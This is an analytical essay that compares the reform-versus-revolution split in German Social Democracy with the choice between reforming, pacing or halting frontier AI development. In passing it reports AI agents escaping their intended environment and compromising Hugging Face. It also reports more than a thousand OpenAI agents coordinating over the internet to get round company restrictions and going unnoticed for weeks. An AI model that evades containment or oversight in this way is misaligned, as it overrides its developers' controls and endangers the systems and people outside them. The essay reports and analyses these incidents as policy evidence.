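# Gradual reform or revolutionary break as models for safer AI development

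## The socialist split and the choice facing AI developers

European socialists of the late nineteenth century agreed that capitalism, the economic system in which private owners hold the land, factories and banks, should end, but they disagreed about how. One wing wanted to reform capitalism law by law until it became a different system, and the other wanted a revolutionary break. The gradual wing became what is now called social democracy, which works through elections, trade unions and law. Before 1914 the name also covered revolutionaries. Over several decades the gradual wing won a great deal, but it gave up abolishing capitalism and settled for regulating it.

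A similar disagreement now runs through the debate about frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Some people who fear what these models could do want to change the companies' practices while the companies carry on. Others want to stop the companies or take them away from their present owners. It is a hypothesis, and at first sight a loose one, that we can learn something about this choice from the history of socialism. Germany is a good place to test it because the two wings spent a quarter of a century in one party there, arguing with each other in print.

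### German Social Democracy from 1891 to 1959

The German Social Democratic Party (SPD) met at Erfurt in October 1891, a year after the law against socialist organisations had lapsed, and adopted a programme in two parts. Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, drafted the first part. He predicted that capitalism would ruin small producers and bring on ever worse crises, and argued that only common ownership of the means of production offered a way out. Eduard Bernstein drafted the second part, a list of demands that a parliament could grant without a revolution, including votes for all men and women over twenty, an eight-hour day, a graduated income tax and free medical care. The programme was rather vague about how these demands would lead to a socialist society.

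Bernstein started the dispute in 1896 with articles in Kautsky's journal *Die Neue Zeit* denying that capitalism was heading for collapse, and in 1899 he turned them into a book. In an extract from that book, *Socialist “Revisionism”* (1899), he urged the party to present itself as what it already was in practice, "a democratic-socialist reform party". His opponents called this revisionism, and Rosa Luxemburg, the sharpest of them, replied that it gave up the goal along with the revolution. At the Dresden congress of 1903 the delegates condemned revisionism by 288 votes to 11. Bernstein kept his membership and his seat in the Reichstag, the national parliament, and the party went on campaigning for the same reforms as before.

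In the election of January 1912, roughly one voter in three chose the Social Democrats, who became the largest party in the Reichstag with 110 of its 397 seats. They still did not enter government, because the emperor appointed the chancellor. Bernstein had written in 1899 that the government would think ten times before it risked a war against the party's determined opposition. In August 1914 the party's deputies voted for the war loans, and the war then split the party. Its opponents of the war founded the Independent Social Democratic Party in April 1917. Kautsky joined, as did Bernstein, the founder of revisionism, and the group around Luxemburg, his fiercest critic. The split therefore did not simply divide reformers from revolutionaries.

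The split later turned violent. In November 1918 mutinous sailors and striking workers brought down the monarchy, and Friedrich Ebert, leader of the majority Social Democrats, took charge of the government and worked towards an elected assembly. Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht helped found a Communist Party at the turn of the year. When an armed rising broke out in Berlin in January 1919, Ebert's colleague Gustav Noske sent in troops, including right-wing nationalist volunteer units, and on 15 January some of these soldiers murdered Luxemburg and Liebknecht. From then on, reformists and revolutionaries belonged to two hostile parties.

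In November 1959, 68 years after the Erfurt Programme, the SPD, by then a West German party, adopted the Godesberg Programme, which no longer listed abolishing capitalism among the party's aims. History News Network's *From Revolution to Reformism* describes the new principle as markets when possible and the state when necessary.

### Reform, halt and takeover

Gradual reform, applied to AI, means changing practice in a series of limited steps while the companies keep operating under their present owners. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes the arrival of powerful AI as an inevitable rite of passage. He wants to reduce the danger that humanity will receive enormous power before its political and social systems are mature enough to wield it.

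A halt means stopping the training of more capable models, either temporarily (a pause) or permanently (a ban). The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI argue for a halt, as do the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) in *Automation and its Discontents*. They fear that advanced AI will escape human control and end human life.

Takeover here means the transfer of ownership or control of AI companies to the state, the public or the workers, not AI systems seizing power. The forum essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues for public control over how AI is developed and deployed and who gains from it, and credits the American senator Bernie Sanders with championing the same cause. It aims to prevent both catastrophe and the concentration of power and wealth in a tiny elite, but expresses unease about handing AI to the present American government. Jacobin's *Is There a Way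 Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens by proposing to constrain the industry's power, a milder demand than the public ownership one might expect from a socialist magazine.

Halt and takeover are both forms of rupture, a deliberate break with the existing order, but some stops count as reform. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This pause counts as reform because OpenAI chose it, set its limits and could end it. In the same report, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI doubted that any company had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Pacing is the general term for slowing the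 growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

Some reformers would go further if others did too. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a statement of 4 June in which Anthropic called an effective slowdown "likely" a good thing and added that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to decide under competitive pressure. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, counts "capability restraint" among three factors on which safe development depends in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Bernstein similarly declined to renounce the right of revolution, which he thought purely speculative, but asked the party to commit to reform.

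Writers disagree about how far apart the camps are. The forum post *Anthropic and Dario's Dream* sorts the debate into people who deny the danger, people who want to proceed gradually with tests and better tools for looking inside models, and people who call for a stop. It places the gradualists closer to the deniers because, it argues, Anthropic is pursuing superintelligence like everyone else. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, since the versions most likely to pass would set safety back. If Leicht is sincere, and there is little reason to doubt it, part of the dispute is between people who fear the same thing but disagree about means, and to that extent it resembles the dispute in the SPD.

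### The proposed correspondences

The history of the socialist split is relevant to AI only if its parts have counterparts in AI development. The table lists the most likely ones. Each row is a claim to be tested, and the last column lists what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

| Part | German Social Democracy | Proposed counterpart in AI | Claim to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Abolition of capitalism | AI that causes no catastrophe and stays under human control | The companies hold this aim apart from their commercial success, and so could lose it |
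| Reform party | The SPD and its allied trade unions | Safety-minded leaders and staff inside frontier AI developers | People can reform an industry from inside a company that profits from it |
| Owners | Industrialists and great landowners | Founders, shareholders and the large firms that finance them | Owners resist safety measures that cost them money or control |
| State | An empire whose parliament could not choose the government | Governments, above all the American and the Chinese, that want AI for national strength | Voters can turn the state against the owners |
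| Mass base | Industrial workers | Workers whom AI displaces, the worried public, AI engineers | At least one of these groups can withhold something the companies need |
| Expected crisis | Economic collapse | A grave accident, mass unemployment, or AI systems that do the research for their own successors | The crisis comes early enough, and leaves people able to act |

The row for the final goal is the most important, and the comparison fits badly there. Socialists wanted to eventually abolish the capitalism they were reforming, whereas Amodei and his colleagues want to build AI and build it well. Only campaigners for a permanent ban have a goal close to abolition, and they are mostly outside the companies.

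The reform party is hardly a better match. The SPD did not run the mines and steelworks whose hours it wanted to shorten, whereas Anthropic employs researchers and sells models in the industry where it asks for restraint. Robert Owen might be a closer match. He was a British mill owner who cut hours in his own factory and then lobbied Parliament to limit them in other factories.

The literature disagrees about who could form a mass base for safer AI. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) looks to the engineers and researchers who build AI systems, because governance reform alone is unlikely to prevent harm and these workers are geopolitically important. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) instead imagines AI company employees in an "AI-loyalist" bloc whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth, opposed by displaced workers. Both can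 be partly right, but the comparison with Ruhr miners changes greatly depending on whether engineers would strike for safety or defend their company. The street movement is also small, whereas the SPD had about a million members by 1914. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a safety community that has mostly played an "inside game", working behind the scenes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which opens at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, argues that the field may get what it wants only with a broader base.

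The socialist and AI cases differ in the crisis each expects, whichever counterparts are chosen. Marxists expected an economic collapse that would discredit the owners and leave the workers alive to replace them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose using AI accidents in a similar way, as warning shots that win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a huge one may come too late for anyone to respond, and that there may be no warning at all. Their own candidate for the crisis is rapid job loss, which is harder to explain away.

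### Who has drawn the comparison

Very few people have compared the socialist split with the choice facing AI developers, and none have done so at length. Sterri and Skjelbred write that social movements from labour to animal liberation have faced the choice between preventing a harm and exploiting it politically. In a footnote, they ask whether socialists should oppose social democratic reforms, despite the good these do, so as not to pacify the working class, and they ask the same about civil rights and animal welfare. They apply one idea from these cases to AI, that relief now can weaken pressure for a larger change later. The footnote does not cover parties, owners or the German split.

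A commenter in an online discussion likened AI researchers to Leninists, saying that they see themselves as a vanguard, hold a utopian vision and dismiss criticism because history is moving in one direction. The comparison concerns leadership style and does not address the choice between reform and rupture. Jedlička uses Marxist movements as an example of how a diagnosis can mobilise people, but he lists social democrats among Marx's detractors, overlooking the decades when the world's largest Marxist party was called Social Democratic.

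Fuller comparisons exist on related subjects. Two forum posts, *The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement* and the longer *How to increase the impact of the EA community II*, compare effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, with the Fabians, British socialists who worked through research, pamphlets and quiet influence on people in office. Neither deals with AI companies. LPE Project's *Algorithmic Imaginaries* applies the theorist André Gorz's idea of "non-reformist" reforms to algorithms. Waging Nonviolence (2021) recounts that Gorz looked in the 1960s for a way past the choice between reform and revolution, and he proposed reforms that shift power and so make larger changes possible. The case for rupture in *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* rests on a different historical example, Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler.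 Searches of the web and of research preprints found no work that compares AI companies with the German party in any detail, though one may exist.

### What the analogy can and cannot show

The comparison with nuclear weapons has had far more attention, and it shows how such reasoning can be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. She found that scholars use it to borrow concepts, to learn what will not work and to make bold proposals discussable, and that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, illustrates why a certain kind of offer tends to fail. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to one of the reviewed studies, this suggests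 that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The German case also suggests a mechanism to look for in AI companies. A party with newspapers, offices and paid officials may drop an aim that puts them at risk. If companies behave similarly, we would expect a developer to loosen its costlier safety promises as its revenue grows, though only the companies' own conduct can show whether this happens.

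The history of the socialist split cannot supply probabilities. Hatz lists the standard objections: history offers no direct counterfactuals, such as a different vote in 1914, the sample is a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. One party officially kept an aim for 68 years and then dropped it, but that does not show how often organisations drop their aims, still less how often companies do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes a similar limit when it draws lessons about transparency from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data. It disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share their motives or will follow the same course.

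The choice of case also strongly affects the conclusion. Gradualism looks like a triumph if we consider the Fabians instead of the Germans, since much of the radical programme they published in 1887, from adult suffrage to the eight-hour day, is now ordinary policy. A reader of the longer Fabian post objected that a group's goals coming true does not show that the group brought them about. The author answered with specific cases, such as the Fabians' role in drafting the Labour Party's 1918 constitution. That is better evidence because it connects the reformers to the result, and the German comparison needs the same kind of evidence.

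Forecasting from this history is even harder because people in the AI debate can read it too. Jedlička points out that when organised groups adopt a diagnosis of their society, they change the society it describes. If an AI company's staff know how the SPD changed, they may guard against the same drift, while campaigners who know it may trust the company less from the start.

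## The case for gradual reform from within

Bernstein argued for gradual reform because he expected capitalism to last, which made factory laws the best socialists could hope for. They would have had little reason to spend decades on such laws if capitalism were about to collapse. People who want to reform AI companies from inside rely on nearly the opposite forecast.

### Bernstein's argument

In *Evolutionary Socialism*, the English translation of his 1899 book, Bernstein tested the prediction that large firms would replace small ones, leaving only a few magnates and a mass of workers who owned nothing. Between the German censuses of 1882 and 1895, the number of people working in firms of one to five persons rose by 24.3 per cent, and in firms of eleven to fifty by 81.8 per cent, while the population rose by only 13.5 per cent. Large firms grew faster still, by 88.7 per cent, but they rarely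 replaced small ones. In some trades, such as woodwork and leatherwork, size brings little advantage. Bakers survive because people want to buy bread near home. Large industry also helps small firms by making their materials cheaper and freeing capital and labour for them to use.

A large company can have many shareholders, so the size of firms does not show who owns them. Bernstein's evidence on ownership came from tax assessments, which showed the number of wealthy people rising. Kautsky had told him at the party's Stuttgart congress that if this were true, "we should never attain our goal". Bernstein answered that the workers' prospects depended on the growth of wealth and on their own intellectual and moral progress, and little on the number of magnates.

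The figures support him less firmly than he suggested. By his own count, large firms were growing fastest, and according to a note in the English edition, Prussian establishments with more than a thousand workers doubled their workforce between 1895 and 1907, from about 339,000 to 710,000. Small firms had survived, as he argued, but economic power could still concentrate in the large ones.

Bernstein then asked whether general crises like those of 1857 and 1873 were still likely. He argued that overproduction in one industry spreads only if that industry is a major customer of the others or if its troubles freeze credit everywhere. He thought a general credit freeze was becoming less probable because rich countries with developed banking could absorb a local failure, and faster transport and news helped merchants adjust. Cartels, agreements among manufacturers to control output and prices,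 could cut production during a glut. Luxemburg objected that credit made crises worse because it let capitalists speculate with other people's money. Bernstein replied that credit could both worsen and ease crises, and that speculation was wildest in new industries and calmed down as people learned how their markets behaved.

He hedged this part of the argument more than his reputation suggests. He thought cartels that relied on protective tariffs would eventually cause crises themselves, and might bring the workers "a new and more hopeless serfdom". He also allowed that wars and other outside events could cause a general crisis at any time. He claimed only that there was no urgent reason to expect one from purely economic causes. A war did cause the crisis that brought down the German empire in 1918.

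The last step in Bernstein's argument was political. In his preface he listed what workers were already winning: factory laws, more democratic local government, legal freedom for trade unions and co-operatives, and standard labour conditions on public contracts. He argued that the more democratic a state became, the less workers would need a political catastrophe or be able to bring one about. He wrote that revolution works faster where a privileged minority blocks progress, but that legislation works better where the obstacle is ordinary people's prejudices or the task is to build lasting economic arrangements. His example was a French law of 1848, the product of a revolution, which imposed a twelve-hour day on all factories at once and went unenforced for a generation.

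### The movement and the final goal

Bernstein's best-known remark was that what people generally call the final goal of socialism was nothing to him and the movement was everything. Many readers took this as an admission that he no longer wanted socialism. In the book's preface he explained that he was indifferent only to the form of the final arrangement, since nobody could know much about it in advance. He regarded the conquest of political power and the expropriation of capitalists as means to other ends, so he was content to leave them in the party's programme. In the conclusion he withdrew the remark insofar as it implied that every general aim was worthless.

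This leaves a rule about tactics. A party should hold to a general principle, focus on aims it can reach soon, and drop any detailed theory of the future that experience contradicts. Bernstein thought the German party already behaved this way and had grown strong by repeatedly ignoring its own resolutions. The rule is sensible, but it makes progress hard to measure, because a party that won't describe its final goal cannot easily tell whether it is getting closer.

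### The race to the top

The case for working inside an AI company began as an argument about research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that many of the worst dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Studying these dangers therefore requires access to the most capable models, and so an organisation that can build them. The company admitted that it did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe. It said that if the problem proved practically unsolvable, its job would be to prove this and warn others. In a slightly less hopeless case, it might help to halt AI progress while research caught up.

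The argument about influence, which is more ambitious, comes from Amodei (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that the danger from AI depends on how people build it and is not a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company can therefore reduce the danger and also make its rivals more careful, which Amodei calls the race to the top. Rivals can copy safety techniques once a company publishes them, and they have to match its good practices if they want to hire the same people. Detailed public accounts of the risks also help outsiders oversee the industry.

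Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. This can work even if nobody at the rival company cares about safety, as long as the company wants the researchers. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

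This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei does not say which practices have spread this way or how often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. At least one company has publicly promised to match another's practice. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, records that when Amodei proposed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" and promised to do the same. But Altman was responding to a public challenge, so this is weak evidence about hiring.

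Amodei also concedes that a company influences its rivals more when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this the main flaw in the strategy. He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practice, and he thinks even Anthropic's own safety practice is still badly inadequate. He adds that Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent from second place, which weakens the reason for being first. Amodei responds by pointing to Anthropic's record of giving up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds that record mixed, and AI companies have also weakened earlier safety promises.

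### Pacing without a halt

During 2026 Anthropic moved from wanting the option of slowing down to wanting an actual slowdown. In a statement on 4 June, it said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or briefly pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic promised to study what a credible slowdown would require. The Internet Governance Project (IGP) replied that people already know roughly what is needed, and that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to it.

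By September 2026, Amodei had decided that companies must improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

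He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while the United States kept its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and had begun working with them by November, but the other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

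Outsiders can judge the evaluators sooner than any other part of the proposal, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are heavy. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

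Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly answers Karpf by asking for the evaluators to become a legal requirement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes the timing: American legislation had largely stalled, and the Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

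- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed private ones would examine the models, with power to block a release or even internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
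- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules. These positions are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that he wants only rules that suit Anthropic, although the problem of the evaluators' pay remains.

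He also announced measures Anthropic was taking on its own, which he described as experiments. For fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. For the law, he proposes 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than a hundred technical employees are moving from work on capabilities to projects that include alignment.

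Amodei calls the six-week pause very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, although forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may reward caution, as they would in a race to the top, or they may not have expected this much caution to cost the company anything.

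Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible. He also thinks it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These beliefs also support pacing. If careful work can make AI safe but takes time, slowing down is valuable, and much more so than stopping.

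### Gradualists outside Anthropic

The September essay drew support from unlikely people, although endorsing an essay required little of them. Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a reform under way at Microsoft, a draft code that ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code concerns how models behave, which is a narrower matter than how fast a company builds them, but a company can adopt it without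 waiting for its rivals.

A more modest kind of gradualism does not require a careful company. In *Ten People on the Inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, argued that a handful of worried employees could do useful work even in a rushed company whose leaders take little interest in the danger. They would have to choose precautions that need few resources and do not get in their colleagues' way. Bernstein admired similar work on town councils by English socialists, who took what they could get from institutions they did not control. Shlegeris's approach is harder to refute than the race to the top because it includes no claim about where the small gains lead, but it also offers less.

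### Which of Bernstein's premises carry over

Both arguments stress learning from evidence. Bernstein wanted socialists to keep "an ever-vigilant eye upon facts and experience", and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had little attachment to its plans and treated them as short-term bets. Both also hold that the situation can be improved. Bernstein denied that the worker's position under capitalism was hopeless, much as Amodei denies that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster.

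Bernstein and Amodei differ on how much time reformers have. Bernstein expected capitalism to be fairly stable for some time, so a failed reform could be tried again under the next parliament. Amodei expects acceleration. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code, and he compares political institutions to a talking tree that needs a whole day to say hello. A gradualist who believes this cannot just assume, as Bernstein did, that there will be time to try again. Pacing is best understood as an attempt to create that time, and if it fails, the case for gradual reform loses its most important premise.

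Democracy is the other large gap. The workers Bernstein wrote about could vote for the parliaments that passed factory laws, and their unions could strike. The people AI may harm do not vote on what an AI company trains, and in the United States they have so far had little success through Congress. Bernstein's own case for reform depended on democracy. He wrote that an appeal to revolution became "a meaningless phrase" once the rights of the propertied minority had ceased to be a serious obstacle to progress. The gradualists mostly leave open whether the owners of AI companies are such an obstacle.

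His economic premises fit AI poorly too. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the field has no counterpart to the thriving small firms in his census tables. He also thought speculation was strongest in new industries, and AI is a very new one.

An agreement among frontier companies to limit the rate of progress would work somewhat like a cartel that cuts output to prevent a glut, which is presumably one reason Amodei expects legal difficulties. Bernstein thought that cartels could soften crises and exploit the public at the same time. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes a similar accusation against Amodei, that slowing "the frontier" sounds like statesmanship and protects the companies already there. Pacing could both soften a crisis and exploit the public. Bernstein advised watching what cartels might do to workers instead of predicting that the cartels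 would fail.

### Millerand and the charge of lending cover

In 1899, the year Bernstein's book appeared, the French socialist Alexandre Millerand tried reform from inside a government. That June, at the height of the Dreyfus affair, when many republicans feared for the republic, he became minister of commerce in René Waldeck-Rousseau's cabinet. The minister of war was General Galliffet, who had helped crush the Paris Commune, the workers' rising of 1871. Jean Jaurès, the best-known French socialist, defended Millerand, and Jules Guesde, who led the country's orthodox Marxists, attacked him.

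Luxemburg made the objection in *The Dreyfus Affair and the Millerand Case* (1899). She argued that a socialist deputy can vote against the government, but a minister shares responsibility for everything it does. She thought the state had captured part of the socialist movement through Millerand, rather than Millerand capturing part of the state for socialism. Her view gained some support in June 1900, when gendarmes shot strikers at Chalon-sur-Saône while Millerand was in the cabinet.

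In December 1899 French socialists voted 818 to 634 that the class struggle did not permit a socialist to join a bourgeois government, but then agreed that exceptional circumstances might justify it. In 1900 the international congress in Paris voted 29 to 9 for a compromise by Kautsky that treated joining such a government as a temporary expedient in an emergency, and required the minister to have the party's approval and act as its delegate. Four years later the Amsterdam congress adopted the German party's Dresden resolution against revisionism, which ruled out joining such governments.

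Critics make the same charge against people who work on safety at AI companies, that their presence reassures the public, investors and new recruits while the company goes on building. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Staff with similar fears have reached opposite conclusions about whether to work at these companies. Trent reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent.

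Gradualists can point to Millerand's law of 1900, which cut the working day to eleven hours in workshops where men worked alongside women or children, and to ten within four years. Guesde's supporters complained that it let some children work longer at first. They were right, but a purely socialist opposition had no prospect of passing a better law. Staying out of government didn't guarantee that socialists would keep to their principles, either. Guesde himself joined the French war cabinet in August 1914.

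In the AI case, gradualists reply by pointing to what would happen if they did not take part. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. This conclusion assumes that Anthropic's participation does not make the race itself more dangerous. If Anthropic had an even chance of building advanced AI first, its participation would raise the overall chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, but a faster race would cancel that gain if it lowered the chance of success by ten points whoever won. Millerand's critics did not have to consider this, because he added respectability to a government that would have existed without him, whereas Anthropic's researchers also help to build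 the models they worry about.

Under Kautsky's compromise, a socialist minister was supposed to answer to a party outside the government that could tell him to leave, though Millerand paid the party little attention. Most versions of the AI argument include no such outside check. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be made safe, but Anthropic itself would decide. His proposed law would give testers the power to block training, which is closer to what Kautsky had in mind. Until a legislature passes something like it, safety staff who join a frontier company have to decide for themselves what would make them resign.

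## The case for a halt

Luxemburg supported many of the reforms Bernstein wanted, and she thought workers had no other way to carry on their daily struggle. She denied only that reforms could replace a revolution. Many people who want to halt AI development hold a similar position. They would welcome better testing and tighter security at AI companies, but do not believe these measures make it safe to continue.

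### Luxemburg's reply to Bernstein

Luxemburg's *Reform or Revolution* began as two series of newspaper articles, one in September 1898 against Bernstein's articles and one in April 1899 against his book. She called the struggle for reforms the means and social revolution the aim. In her view, Bernstein had turned the means into the aim, and a party that followed him would have nothing to distinguish it from middle-class radicals.

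Luxemburg disputed Bernstein's claim that credit and cartels were making general economic crises less likely. She argued that capitalist industry tends to produce more than people can buy. Credit lets manufacturers expand beyond their own capital and sell faster, so output runs even further ahead of demand. When sales falter, lenders pull back just when trade most needs credit. She thought cartels would not help either, because a cartel raises profits in one industry at the expense of the others, so the whole economy cannot form cartels at once. Cartel members also sell cheaply abroad, which makes competition there fiercer.

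In the revised edition of 1908, Luxemburg added that general crises had broken out in 1900 and 1907, and that the second was worst in the countries with the most developed credit and trusts. This was a fair point against Bernstein. But she also thought capitalism was heading for its own destruction, and it has since survived the crises of 1929 and 2008.

Luxemburg was more ambivalent about trade unions, whose work she called "a sort of labour of Sisyphus" but also indispensable. She argued that ruined shopkeepers and craftsmen kept looking for jobs and pulling wages down, while rising productivity kept shrinking the workers' share of what they produced. Unions could win their members the going rate, but they could not change the forces that set it. She was right that the gains needed constant defence but too pessimistic about their size. Real wages in industrial countries rose several times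 over in the following century, and labour's share of income did not fall steadily.

Luxemburg's most famous claim is that people who choose legal reform in place of revolution choose "a different goal", not a calmer and slower road to the same one. Feudal law had spelled out what a serf owed his lord, so rulers could repeal those duties one at a time. No law obliges a worker to enter a factory; he goes because he owns nothing else to live on, and a parliament cannot repeal that. She compared Bernstein to a policeman in a Russian story who seizes a suspect by the collar and finds he has none. But parliaments can do more than repeal laws. After 1945 the British Parliament nationalised the coal mines and railways by ordinary legislation, though the miners went on working for wages.

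Luxemburg's claim that reformers and revolutionaries have different goals fits AI more easily than it fitted socialism. She had to argue that Bernstein's method would lead to something other than socialism, whereas Amodei and supporters of a permanent ban openly want different things. But a supporter of a temporary pause may share Amodei's goal and disagree only about how much delay it requires.

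### Why slowing down might not be enough

The case for a halt starts from the gap between what AI systems can do and what their makers can control. As with wages in Luxemburg's argument, safety research can improve every year and still fall behind if capabilities improve faster. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites a breach that became public in July. More than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders chose a frightening case to promote his bill, but the delay is a serious problem whatever one thinks of the bill, because a company cannot correct behaviour it has not seen.

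Some safety work also speeds up the AI development it is supposed to make safe, much as Luxemburg thought credit worsened the crises it was supposed to soften. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on training models with people's ratings of the models' answers. The technique made models better behaved, but it also helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, which started the present commercial race. Companies would probably have found some other way to make a usable chatbot, so this is more a reason to choose safety projects carefully than to give them up.

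The case for a halt also rests on competition between companies. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and the danger remains because the rivals continue. Every company may therefore prefer a general stop and still keep going. Sanders's office quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and complained on 3 September that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. Anthropic has since delayed its next model by six weeks, which is much less than the promises suggested.

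People inside the companies make the argument too. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026) names two employees who support a ban: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Their signatures do not show what most of their colleagues believe, but both took some risk by publicly opposing their employers' plans.

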